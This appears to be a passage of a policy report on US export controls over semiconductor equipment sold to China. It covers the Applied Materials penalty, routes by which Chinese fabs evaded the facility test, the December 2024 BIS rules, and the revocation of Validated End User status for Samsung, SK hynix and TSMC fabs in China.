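Applied Materials knew who the customer was and that it was under restrictions. Its compliance group had told senior executives about the letter on the day it arrived, in an email headed "SMIC Now a Restricted Military End-User". The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine met the criteria on an internal checklist.

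The checklist rested on a legal mistake. The compliance group thought enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the equipment into a foreign product, and it paid particular attention to labour hours. Substantial transformation is a test in customs law and does not appear in the EAR. Foreign-made goods can fall outside the EAR if they contain a small enough share of controlled US parts, usually no more than 25 per cent, but BIS said the equipment was not foreign-made. Production had begun in the United States, and almost all the parts needed to finish the equipment had come from there.

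In the order, BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, and Applied Materials (2026) gave the same explanation when it announced the settlement. The misunderstanding also suited the company's financial interests. The company estimated that losing SMIC's implanter business would cost it $112 million to $150 million a year, and that losing all of its SMIC business would have a total economic impact of more than $1 billion a year. It used the Korean route only for SMIC and kept shipping implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester.

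The order leaves other companies unsure how much foreign work would be enough. BIS rejected the customs test, but ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, a law-firm commentary, notes that BIS offered no clear standard to replace it. The order relies heavily on the parts' US origin, so a company that bought most of its parts elsewhere might still have an argument.

### Why the facility test played no part

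Fifty-five of the charges depended on SMIC or its subsidiaries being on the Entity List, and the attempt in November 2020 depended on the letter about military end use. All the conduct took place before BIS introduced the facility rule in October 2022. BIS therefore did not need to prove which chips the six subsidiaries that received machines were making, or in which buildings.

If SMIC had not been on any list and the same shipments had happened two years later, BIS would have had to consider the buildings that received them. The unknown-node rule would have made this easier for BIS. Ion implanters are on the control list, so Applied Materials would have needed a licence for any building it could not show to be mature. Shipments to buildings it knew to be mature would have been outside the control, so part of the $118.5 million in sales might have been lawful.

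The dual-build plan would also have faced a licence requirement that did not exist in 2021. Even if the finished machines had been foreign products outside the EAR, the control on US persons would have required the American parent company to get a licence before arranging their shipment to an advanced Chinese-owned fab. A Korean subsidiary acting independently might not have needed one, because the definition of a US person includes a US company's foreign branches but not a separate company formed under Korean law. McGuire's remark about overseas subsidiaries concerns this gap.

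The BIS report for fiscal 2025 describes three cases as landmarks, and none of them involved proof of what a fab was making. One was the Applied Materials case. Another was a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design products to listed organisations. In the third, three people were charged with conspiring to send servers to China through Southeast Asia. Showing that a customer was on a public list is much easier than reconstructing what a seller knew about a building in Shanghai several years earlier.

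### Whether the penalties deter

Applied Materials paid $252.5 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. It also agreed to two audits of its exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports but can activate it if the company fails to pay or to complete the audits. BIS said in its announcement that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at the company.

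The penalty is large by BIS's standards, since its administrative penalties for all of 2025 came to $108 million, mostly from Cadence. It was about one per cent of Applied Materials' annual revenue, and roughly a quarter of what the company thought it would lose each year without SMIC's business. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has said that the maximum fines are too low to deter violations, as reported in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. The maximum fine for a violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. A company weighing the risk would also consider how likely BIS is to find out and how many years that may take. BIS announced this penalty in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the last shipment in the case, and the penalty did not remove the machines from SMIC's fabs.

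## How the facility test is evaded, and the December 2024 response

A Chinese chipmaker can get foreign machines into an advanced fab by breaking US export rules, either by lying about where a machine is going or by moving it later without authorization. It can also stay within the rules by buying from a supplier they don't cover, or by buying before a new rule takes effect. Press reports tend to call all of this evasion, but better enforcement can stop only the breaches. Closing the lawful gaps requires changing the rules.

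BIS tried to do some of both on 2 December 2024, when it issued a rule on chipmaking tools together with a long list of named companies.

### Machines that move after delivery

The simplest way to evade the test is to order a machine for a building that makes mature chips and use it in one that makes advanced chips. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe a version in which the supplier delivers to a warehouse and the customer later installs the machine in any fab it chooses. The three write for the research firm SemiAnalysis and favour tighter controls. They don't identify a machine that was diverted this way, so their account shows that the gap existed but not how often anyone used it.

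The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to a specific case in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the companion to the December rule. It listed SMIC's research company in Shanghai and a technology centre in Beijing. BIS found that both had acquired, or tried to acquire, US tools or components, but it alleged only a risk that these would support advanced-node production at the fabs of listed organisations. It gave no dates and did not describe any machines. To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it poses a risk, which is a much lower standard than a court would require.

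A research company would be a good cover for buying machines meant for production. The facility test doesn't apply to a building where only development occurs, and engineers there can plausibly order the same machines as a volume fab.

### Two fabs and a wafer bridge

A wafer bridge moves wafers between buildings, so the machine doesn't have to move. Patel and colleagues report that one such bridge, an automated overhead track, connects two SMIC fabs, one of which makes advanced logic chips. They regard the pair as effectively one fab with a continuous clean room, but US rules treated each building as a separate facility.

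If the mature fab carries out even a few steps on advanced wafers, it is a production site, and a supplier that knows this needs a licence. The bridge between the two fabs helps SMIC because a supplier can't easily tell what crosses it, and outside analysts can't tell either. Patel and colleagues ask whether readers really believe the fabs share nothing. That is a fair question, but it is not an observation of advanced wafers in the mature fab.

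The published accounts also disagree. Patel and colleagues write that the mature building could import dual-use tools freely, but SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. McCaul's version, in which SMIC's other fabs needed licences but faced a milder review, fits that listing better. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, also described a bridge, between SMIC's leading-edge Shanghai fab and an older one that processes 200-millimetre wafers. Leading-edge fabs use 300-millimetre wafers, and a machine set up for one size generally can't process the other. A bridge between those two fabs would therefore be of little use for making advanced chips, so the article may have misidentified the older fab.

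The bridge probably exists, and BIS listed connected buildings as a warning sign within five weeks of the SemiAnalysis report. The public evidence that advanced wafers cross the bridge is much weaker.

### Buying through other firms

Evidence of purchases through intermediaries is stronger because it includes an official finding of a breach that names both the buyers and the fabs they were buying for. In *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai), had acquired US chipmaking equipment for two SMIC subsidiaries in Beijing without the required licences. The finding doesn't specify which machines they bought or when, so the purchases may predate the December 2024 rule.

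The breach depended on SMIC being on the Entity List, as did most of the charges against Applied Materials. The same method would also work against the facility test, because a seller that is mistaken about who its customer is will also be mistaken about which building the goods are going to.

Patel and colleagues describe a larger and less certain pattern around Huawei. Many fabs and suppliers that they believe Huawei controls were not on the Entity List in October 2024, and some were building next to companies that were. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up working with gallium nitride (a material used in power and radio chips), was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Patel and colleagues find it hard to believe that nothing would pass between the two sites. They may be right, but a real gallium nitride company also needs a clean room and many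 of the same kinds of machine, and a satellite picture can't show which explanation is correct.

They estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it with US companies, which would have made the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the equipment must have come through ordinary sales, many of them lawful, because that is too much to smuggle. A supplier needed no licence to sell ordinary tools to an unlisted company for a building that made only mature chips, even if Huawei backed the company, unless the supplier knew of a restricted use or user.

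### Understated nodes

A fab can also evade the test without moving production, by describing its chips as less advanced than they are. The main public example is CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. Patel and colleagues say it renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing it. They also say the October 2023 rule's new half-pitch calculation had put CXMT's chips back on the unrestricted side of the 18 nm limit.

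These are two separate complaints. A new label could mislead a careless supplier but had no legal effect, because the limit applied to the chip's dimensions, not its name. If the new calculation took CXMT's chips outside the limit, its suppliers were obeying the rule. Patel and colleagues note that Applied Materials had made more than $3 billion from CXMT and hint that lobbying shaped the change, but they offer no evidence. In January 2025, BIS admitted that DRAM sold as 18 nm did not match its theoretical model, which suggests that the formula was a large part of the problem.

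### Foreign plants and early orders

Some of the most useful workarounds required no deception. Patel and colleagues give the example of an etch chamber needed for the newest type of transistor. Lam Research could not send it to China from its US factories, but could lawfully sell it from its plant in Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, provided no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. They say Applied Materials and KLA used their Singapore plants similarly.

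This differs from the shipments through South Korea for which BIS fined Applied Materials, because production of those machines had begun in Massachusetts. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, one industry analyst argued that none of the specific restrictions applied to what SMIC and Huawei were doing, although the October 2022 rule was clearly meant to prevent it. That is too sweeping as a statement of law, but it helps explain why there have been so few prosecutions for supplying tools to SMIC.

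Stockpiling is lawful too if the machines arrive before a restriction applies and nobody lies about their use. Patel and colleagues say that equipment sales to China rose sharply as Chinese firms bought ahead of rules they expected. Toolmakers' published revenue by region confirms the increase, but the motive is less certain because Chinese companies were also building many mature fabs at the time and would have bought a lot of equipment anyway.

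### What the chips themselves show

Independent laboratories can buy a Chinese phone, take out its chips and measure them under an electron microscope. These teardowns are much better evidence of what SMIC can make than its own announcements, which contain little information about advanced chips.

In 2022, the Canadian firm TechInsights identified SMIC's first known 7 nm chip, a processor for mining bitcoin. The most advanced SMIC process the firm had seen before was 14 nm (TechInsights, *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*). The Taipei Times (2022) reported that SMIC was already shipping the new chip by July 2022, and a person familiar with the matter confirmed the finding. SMIC had therefore developed a 7 nm process and begun selling chips made with it before BIS introduced the facility test in October 2022.

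Huawei's 2023 phone used a more mature version, which SMIC calls N+2, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. The latest version, N+3, appears in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares a cross-section of one of these processors with a chip made on N6, an older TSMC process.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
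| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Spacing of the lowest metal wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of those wires | Quadruple | Double |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Not available to SMIC | Used in the process |

Quadruple patterning divides one printed pattern twice, so four lines fit where the lithography machine could print one. Each division adds deposition and etching steps, and small alignment errors build up. SMIC therefore fits slightly more transistors into each square millimetre than TSMC's process does, but at a higher cost and with less control. The processor performs about as well as a top Android phone from three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts but does less work than Apple's low-power core does with one watt, though some of that gap comes from Huawei's design.

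Chinese memory has advanced too. Some of the phones contained DRAM from CXMT, packaged in November 2025, with a density that Ahmad and Wagner put at about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, or roughly 0.32 gigabits in the units that BIS uses. That is above both the current limit of 0.20 and the limit of 0.288 that BIS set in December 2024. The figure is approximate because Ahmad and Wagner inferred the die's size from X-ray scans, but it exceeds the current limit by a wide margin. A building that fabricates these dies is therefore an advanced-node facility, whatever CXMT calls the process. Other phones in the same range used newer memory from Samsung, so Huawei had not switched entirely to Chinese DRAM.

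Teardowns don't show how many chips SMIC makes, but one model-based estimate from September 2025 put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

SMIC's accounts are a poor guide to its advanced output because they combine old and new processes. In the second quarter of 2026, its fabs ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the stronger demand to AI-related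 products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Manufacturers usually make many of these with older processes.

Huawei's AI chips are an unreliable measure too. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other companies, so some of its processors may contain no silicon from SMIC.

### Why advanced chips do not prove evasion

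Making an advanced chip in China does not itself violate US export rules. Any violation lies in how someone supplied, moved or serviced the equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China*, an article about a report by a congressional advisory commission, calls SMIC's volume production of 7 nm chips a sign that Chinese companies can overcome the sanctions. That may be true, but the production alone does not prove that anyone broke the rules.

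SMIC had machines it had bought before its 2020 listing or received under licence, and it could also buy lawfully from Chinese toolmakers and from foreign companies not covered by the rules. Experts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough* said a 7 nm process was technically possible without the most advanced equipment. The finished chip looks the same whether the fab obtained its etching machine in 2019, under licence in 2021 or through a shell company in 2024.

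Growth in output is somewhat better evidence than a chip's existence. A fab can't keep increasing output without more machines, so if the capacity estimates are right, SMIC must have obtained more equipment after October 2022 or converted mature lines. Only purchase records, serial numbers or witnesses can show which machines arrived unlawfully, and BIS has published very few of these details.

Process knowledge is easier to transfer than equipment. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. A US supplier that knows which SMIC buildings to avoid supplying will then have to monitor Hua Hong's buildings as well.

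### The warning sign for connected buildings

BIS addressed the wafer bridge in its know-your-customer guidance, Supplement No. 3 to part 732 of the EAR. The December 2024 rule added eight warning signs to that guidance, numbered 20 to 27. Number 27 applies when the buyer's facility is "physically connected" to a facility where production of advanced-node chips occurs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its principle that each building is a separate facility. But if a connection allows chip production to run across several buildings, the exporter must treat it as a sign that advanced-node production occurs in all of them. They all then fall under § 744.23 unless the exporter can show that the building receiving the goods does no advanced-node production.

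A seller can usually resolve a warning sign through its own enquiries, but here BIS tells it to request an advisory opinion. Without that opinion, the two buildings count as a single facility for the licence requirements of § 744.23, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also explains.

Suppose an unlisted Chinese company makes 14 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in the next, with an overhead track joining them. Before December 2024, a US supplier could send an ordinary etching machine to the 28 nm building without a licence if it had good grounds to believe the building did no advanced work. Now the supplier needs either a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial, or an opinion from BIS that the building is separate in practice. The same applies to tubing and chemicals for the 28 nm line.

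The December 2024 change mainly affects proof, because a building that processed advanced wafers already counted as a production site. The seller now bears the risk of not knowing whether a building processes them, which is sensible when only the chipmaker knows what is on the track. The change also makes it harder to supply a mature fab whose bridge carries no advanced wafers.

BIS left some doubt about which connections count. In its main description, it refers to a link that allows production across buildings, but in its example it specifies only that the buildings are physically connected. A covered footbridge for staff fits the example but perhaps not the main description.

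The warning sign does not cover neighbouring facilities that have no physical link. PXW and Pengjin are on opposite sides of a street, and a van can carry sealed boxes of wafers between two such sites. If that happened, the second building would still legally be a production site, but the seller would have no special reason to suspect it. The sign also does not help a seller that has never heard of the bridge, although a published report or a clear satellite picture would make it harder for the seller to claim ignorance.

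### Foreign-made machines

BIS had found that purchases from foreign plants were continuing, and it aimed two new foreign direct product rules at those purchases. One rule is based on the destination and the other on the customer.

Patel and colleagues had suggested controlling any tool with US content if it was going to a restricted customer. BIS did this in part. It abolished the usual minimum share of US content for many tools that contain a US-origin chip, but exempted most shipments from partner countries.

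The exemptions depend on the machine, where it ships from and where the seller is headquartered. BIS also created a new category, 3B993, for machines that help make advanced chips but that mature fabs also use. It includes some older lithography machines, equipment that deposits hard masks for multiple patterning, and instruments that measure whether successive patterns line up. SMIC's N+3 process relies heavily on multiple patterning.

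The table shows how the December 2024 text applies to foreign-made machines that contain a chip and would otherwise be outside US control. A "named fab" is one that BIS has made subject to the customer-based rule through the Entity List.

| Shipment to China | Ordinary tool (3B991) for a named fab | 3B993 tool for a named fab | Tool on the most advanced list, any buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Japan, by a Japanese company | No licence | No licence | No licence |
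| From Japan, by a Chinese-owned company | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| From Malaysia, by a Japanese company | No licence | Licence | Licence* |
| From Malaysia, by a US company's subsidiary | Licence | Licence | Licence* |

*Unless Malaysia adopts equivalent controls.

The rule in the last row largely closes the route that Patel and colleagues described. Lam's Malaysian plant now appears to need a US licence for the special etch chamber whoever the Chinese buyer is, and for ordinary machines if the buyer is a named fab. BIS left the case in the top row to its allies. A Japanese company can ship even a 3B993 machine from Japan to a named fab if the Japanese government allows it, so the rule's effectiveness depends on Japan's own controls.

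Since BIS extended the customer-based rule in January 2025, putting a known advanced logic or DRAM fab under a new company name no longer exempts it from the rule. But foreign sellers now have the same trouble as US sellers in finding out what is made in a building.

### Named companies and hidden buyers

In December 2024, BIS published part of the list of advanced fabs it had earlier declined to give exporters. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List and applied the customer-based rule to nine of them and to seven it had listed earlier. For these 16, officials and suppliers no longer have to establish what each building makes.

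The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted Huawei's suspected network directly by listing three fab companies, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Si'En Qingdao. It cited a significant risk that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make its own advanced chips. BIS did not have to show that any of them was already making such chips, so the listings avoid a weakness of the facility test for fabs still under construction.

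Most of the other new names were companies other than fabs, including Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and Piotech and suppliers of gases, materials and design software. BIS listed them to stop China from replacing foreign machines with its own. For the same reason, it removed the front-end limit from § 744.23(a)(4), the clause on making chipmaking equipment. With the limit in place, a Chinese toolmaker could claim that US parts were for packaging machines and then put them into etching machines.

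A list can't include a company that BIS doesn't know about, so several of the new warning signs concern buyers who may be acting for someone else:

- A distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier normally customises or installs for its user.
- A new customer shares senior managers or lead process engineers with a listed company, particularly if it wants what the supplier used to sell to that company.
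- A new customer wants an item that the supplier designed or modified for a former customer now on the list.
- A fab that says it makes mature chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.

These should make it harder for a toolmaker to keep supplying engineers it knows after they move from a listed fab to an unlisted one, and then claim not to have noticed. They are less useful to a supplier new to the market, which won't recognise the engineers or the specification. They would also miss an intermediary that orders a standard machine and has a plausible factory of its own.

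The last sign on the list addresses understated nodes, as does the switch from half-pitch to cell size and density for DRAM. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a memory chip's density, whereas the manufacturer chooses the name of its process. But a laboratory can measure a chip only after it is made, and by then the fab has most of its equipment. BIS applied the customer-based rule to nine newly listed organisations, but CXMT was not one of them.

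Patel and colleagues had warned that a company can set up new entities faster than officials can list them. They thought BIS should assume that all fabs in China are interchangeable, which is close to the reasoning behind the 2026 proposals in Congress to control whole companies.

### Machines already in China

The December rule did less about machines that had already arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that moving a machine from a warehouse to the fab for which the supplier intended it is not a transfer, so the move needs a new licence only if the machine goes to a different user or a restricted use. This settles the law on routing machines through warehouses, but BIS still has to find out which fab received the machine.

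BIS set up proper tracking for only one company. It listed Wuhan Xinxin, a chipmaker that it thought might move into advanced production, but let suppliers continue selling it some older equipment under a new licence exception. The conditions are strict:

- The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and report the installation within 30 days.
- Each year, it must confirm that the machine is not making advanced-node chips.
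- If it learns that the machine is being used for them, it has one business day to tell BIS.

Notices, installation reports and annual checks would be a good way to catch machines that move between buildings, but they apply only to listed companies that BIS has chosen to favour. An unlisted mature fab can buy the same machine without them.

BIS also left time to stockpile. The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the new equipment categories and both foreign direct product rules, because BIS wanted to give them time to classify their products and prepare. During those four weeks, a Chinese fab could take delivery of machines that would soon require a licence.

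After that, control depends mainly on servicing. Fab tools need spare parts, software and skilled repair, and two of the new warning signs cover requests for help with existing machines. One applies if a third party has altered the machine for a more advanced use, and the other if the supplier isn't sure that the original export had the licence it needed. A diverted machine may therefore be discovered when it breaks down and its owner calls the manufacturer.

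A machine that arrived lawfully before the rules changed raises neither warning sign. US parts for it still need a licence if it is in an advanced building, but a fab that stocked up on parts early, or has found a Chinese company to make them, can keep the machine running for years.

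## Foreign-owned fabs in China: permission by named site

South Korean and Taiwanese companies own several large advanced-node fabs in China. The facility test applies to these fabs as it does to Chinese-owned ones, and ownership matters only when BIS decides whether to grant a licence.

| Site | Owner | Chips | Estimated share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 40% of its NAND |
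| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK hynix, which bought the plant from Intel | NAND | About 20% of its NAND |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Logic at 28 nm and 16 nm | Not a memory plant |

The shares are widely quoted press estimates from October 2023. They have probably changed since, because both Korean companies are also expanding at home.

Fortune (2023) reported that companies such as Samsung and TSMC keep most of their high-tech production in their home countries and use their Chinese plants for more mature chips. But a chip that is not among Samsung's most advanced can still exceed a US threshold, such as 128 layers for NAND. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes mostly mature chips, but it also makes 16 nm chips, which count as advanced under US rules.

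### The letters of October 2022

BIS released its first facility rule on 7 October 2022. By 11 October, it had told Samsung and SK hynix that they could keep importing equipment for a year, according to KED Global. Intel, which was still operating the Dalian plant, also announced a one-year reprieve, as Kim reported in *SK Hynix's Dalian NAND Factory in China Also Freed from US Sanctions*. TSMC received one for Nanjing.

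In a statement carried by TechPowerUp's *SK hynix to Maintain Current Production at Global Fabs* (2022), SK hynix said its letter authorised the company and its existing suppliers to do what was necessary to "maintain current production" in China without further licences. The company said it could receive equipment there for both developing and producing DRAM.

It is less clear whether the letters allowed expansion. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its authorisation let it maintain operations in Nanjing. But sources quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *TSMC gets 1-year US license for China chip expansion* (2022) said TSMC could keep ordering American tools for its planned expansion. Pan (2022) reported that the company's finance chief told investors the permission covered both 28 nm and 16 nm. The annual report and the sources could both be right if BIS counted an expansion already under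 way as part of current operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security told suppliers to get a copy of the letter from the company that held it, and to work out with that company whether a sale met the conditions. A large toolmaker with a long-standing customer could do this. A one-year permission was still a poor basis for planning a fab, whose machines run for many years.

### Validated End User status

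In October 2023, BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix more durable permission through its Validated End User (VEU) programme. A VEU is a named company that can receive listed items at listed addresses without its suppliers having to apply for licences. BIS created the programme in 2007, and a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies decides who qualifies. SK hynix's Wuxi company had been on the list since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an company since 2013, so BIS only had to expand the range of items they could receive.

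The new entries, in the Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), were generous:

- **Samsung** could receive any item subject to the EAR that was necessary for developing or producing NAND, at one address on North Xiaohe Road in Xi'an.
- **SK hynix** could receive any item necessary for developing or producing DRAM, at Lot K7 in the Wuxi High-tech Zone.

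Both entries excluded EUV lithography equipment, along with the parts, software and technology specially designed for it. The programme as a whole excludes items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The companies could use what they received only for civil purposes. BIS also exempted both companies from the factory clause and the matching control on US persons.

Samsung's entry did not allow a supplier to send DRAM equipment to Xi'an or NAND equipment to another Samsung site. At the listed address, though, the supplier did not have to ask what each building made. The entries had no expiry date and no limit on the number of machines, wafers or memory layers, so on their published terms they allowed both companies to expand and upgrade as far as they could without EUV. The exclusion of EUV mattered more in Wuxi than in Xi'an, because chipmakers use EUV for some layers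 of the newest DRAM but have generally not needed it for NAND.

TSMC waited longer for VEU status. In October 2023, TrendForce's *TSMC to Receive One More Year of Exemption* (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the Nanjing fab could keep operating for the foreseeable future if TSMC made no significant technical upgrades there. In May 2024, TSMC told the Taipei Times that VEU status had replaced its letters. The company was then adding 28 nm capacity in Nanjing for Chinese customers, so Washington does not seem to have objected to expansion at an older node.

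### The withdrawal

In *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented its widening of the Korean entries as part of a partnership with South Korea to secure chip supply chains. Less than two years later, under a new administration, BIS called the same arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", although it had written the exemption into its own regulations after a review by several departments.

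The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the announcement on 29 August 2025 in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). BIS said it would license the companies to run their existing fabs, but did not intend to license capacity expansions or technology upgrades. The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication, until 31 December, to obtain licences.

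The rule removed Samsung's company in Xi'an, SK hynix's in Wuxi and Intel's in Dalian from the list. Intel had already sold the Dalian business in a deal that closed earlier that year, as The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* noted, so that removal affected SK hynix rather than Intel. TSMC was not in the announcement but said its Nanjing site would lose its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

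The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that the three removals would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Its 2022 estimate of 25 a year for all the new chipmaking end-use requirements was therefore far too low, unless BIS already planned to exempt the biggest foreign customers. BIS now puts the total burden at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, which may cover filling in the form but excludes the wait for an answer.

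The revocation changed only the list of validated end users. It left in place the review policy in § 744.23, under which BIS presumes approval for customers headquartered in allied countries. A policy of refusing to license expansion at Korean-owned fabs is hard to reconcile with that presumption. BIS announced the refusal policy in a press release, not in the regulation.

### Annual licences for 2026

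The US granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026 just before their old status lapsed, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC announced an annual licence for its Nanjing fab on 1 January. Benzinga's *TSMC Secures One-Year US Export License To Keep China Chip Operations Running* (2026) reported that TSMC's vendors did not need separate approvals. If the Korean licences work the same way, BIS has avoided most of the 1,000 licence applications it had expected.

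The licences let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology to the fabs, up to set quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). They do not cover equipment to upgrade technology or expand capacity, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). SK hynix would not discuss its licences with Nam, so it is hard to judge how restrictive the quantity limits are.

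Suppose a US toolmaker wants to sell ten etching machines to Samsung in Xi'an. In 2024, it could ship them without applying for a licence, whether Samsung wanted to replace worn-out machines, add a production line or make chips with more layers. In 2026, it can ship replacements if they fit within the quantities allowed for the year. Machines for a new line or a more advanced process need a separate licence, which BIS has said it does not intend to grant.

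Unlike the facility test, the annual licences require officials to decide how much a fab may make and how advanced its next product may be. To do this, officials must distinguish maintenance from growth.

### The empty clean room in Dalian

SK hynix wants to fill an empty clean room at its second Dalian plant with American machines. The company argues that this would not be an expansion because it built the room in 2023, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). Under Secretary Kessler disagreed at a meeting in late October 2026, though the Commerce Department had not formally refused a licence.

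Kessler's reading of the word is more convincing, because chipmakers normally measure a fab's capacity by how many wafers it can process in a month, and an empty room can't process any. AsiaOne's sources say that Solidigm, the SK hynix subsidiary that sells memory from Dalian, also needs to make more sophisticated NAND there, which would be an upgrade on any reading. SK hynix has a stronger complaint about fairness, since it built the room while Washington was widening its permissions for Korean fabs.

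The company also offered to invest in the United States in return. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, partly with revenue from a larger Dalian plant. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Besides a licence, the company would have needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on outbound investment. The Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce did.

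Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026, with the Dalian licences still not granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The governor's office blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path, but that only partly explains the decision. One source also pointed to a slowdown in the NAND market, where prices fell across all product lines in November. SK hynix had already suspended a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm's shares.

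The terms for 2027 are not yet settled. In November, SK hynix was negotiating a separate licence for equipment to keep Dalian running. *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reports that in early December the Korean companies had not yet received permission for their fabs in China. They will need it even if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools that would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from its new restrictions.

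### Does allied ownership make a fab safe?

The argument for exempting these fabs starts with their owners' strong commercial reasons to guard their equipment and recipes. Samsung and SK hynix compete with the Chinese memory makers that would benefit most from getting their machines. The intermediaries that BIS caught buying tools for SMIC, by contrast, had an incentive to pass the tools on.

The supply argument is strongest for existing production. Samsung and SK hynix could not quickly replace 40 per cent of their NAND or DRAM, and their customers include American companies. The argument is weaker for new capacity in Dalian, at least for now, since the research firm TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027. Fortune also quoted an expert who said the United States could have "less control and visibility" over China's chip industry. Foreign owners depend on American parts and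 service, so Washington can ask them for information that a Chinese owner might withhold.

Critics of the exemption can reply that the machines are in China, whoever owns them. One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for the 2022 controls was that the Chinese government can demand information and assistance from companies. Fabs can also be sold, as Dalian was. If a Korean owner sold a plant to a Chinese company, Washington could stop new deliveries, but hundreds of machines might already be inside. The sale might need US authorisation, but that requirement would be difficult to enforce against a Chinese buyer.

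Skills are even harder to control. Local engineers who learn to run an advanced memory line can take a job with a Chinese competitor, and limits on machine deliveries don't prevent that. This is an argument for closing the fabs, which the US government has not tried to do. Freezing the fabs' technology only limits what the next group of engineers can learn.

BIS publicly argued that fairness to US companies was at stake, since no US-owned fab had VEU status. This argument has some force for Micron, the main American memory maker, which has no wafer fab in China and competes with two companies that do. It has less force for American toolmakers, because VEU status made it easier for them to sell to some of their largest customers in China, and they lose orders under the ban on expansion.

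The present compromise may not last. An industry expert told 권 that the Korean companies have to keep upgrading their Chinese plants to lower production costs, even though the plants don't make their most advanced products. A former senior Commerce official has warned, in Edaily's *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려"* (2026), that yearly permits could gradually leave the plants making chips with outdated processes. Some of their customers might then turn to Yangtze Memory Technologies, the Chinese NAND maker that is already putting pressure on both companies.

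Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. He notes that China's state-run Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. This problem doesn't make the restrictions wrong, but Washington doesn't face it when it refuses a licence for SMIC.

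## From single buildings to companies and whole countries: the MATCH Act and its critics

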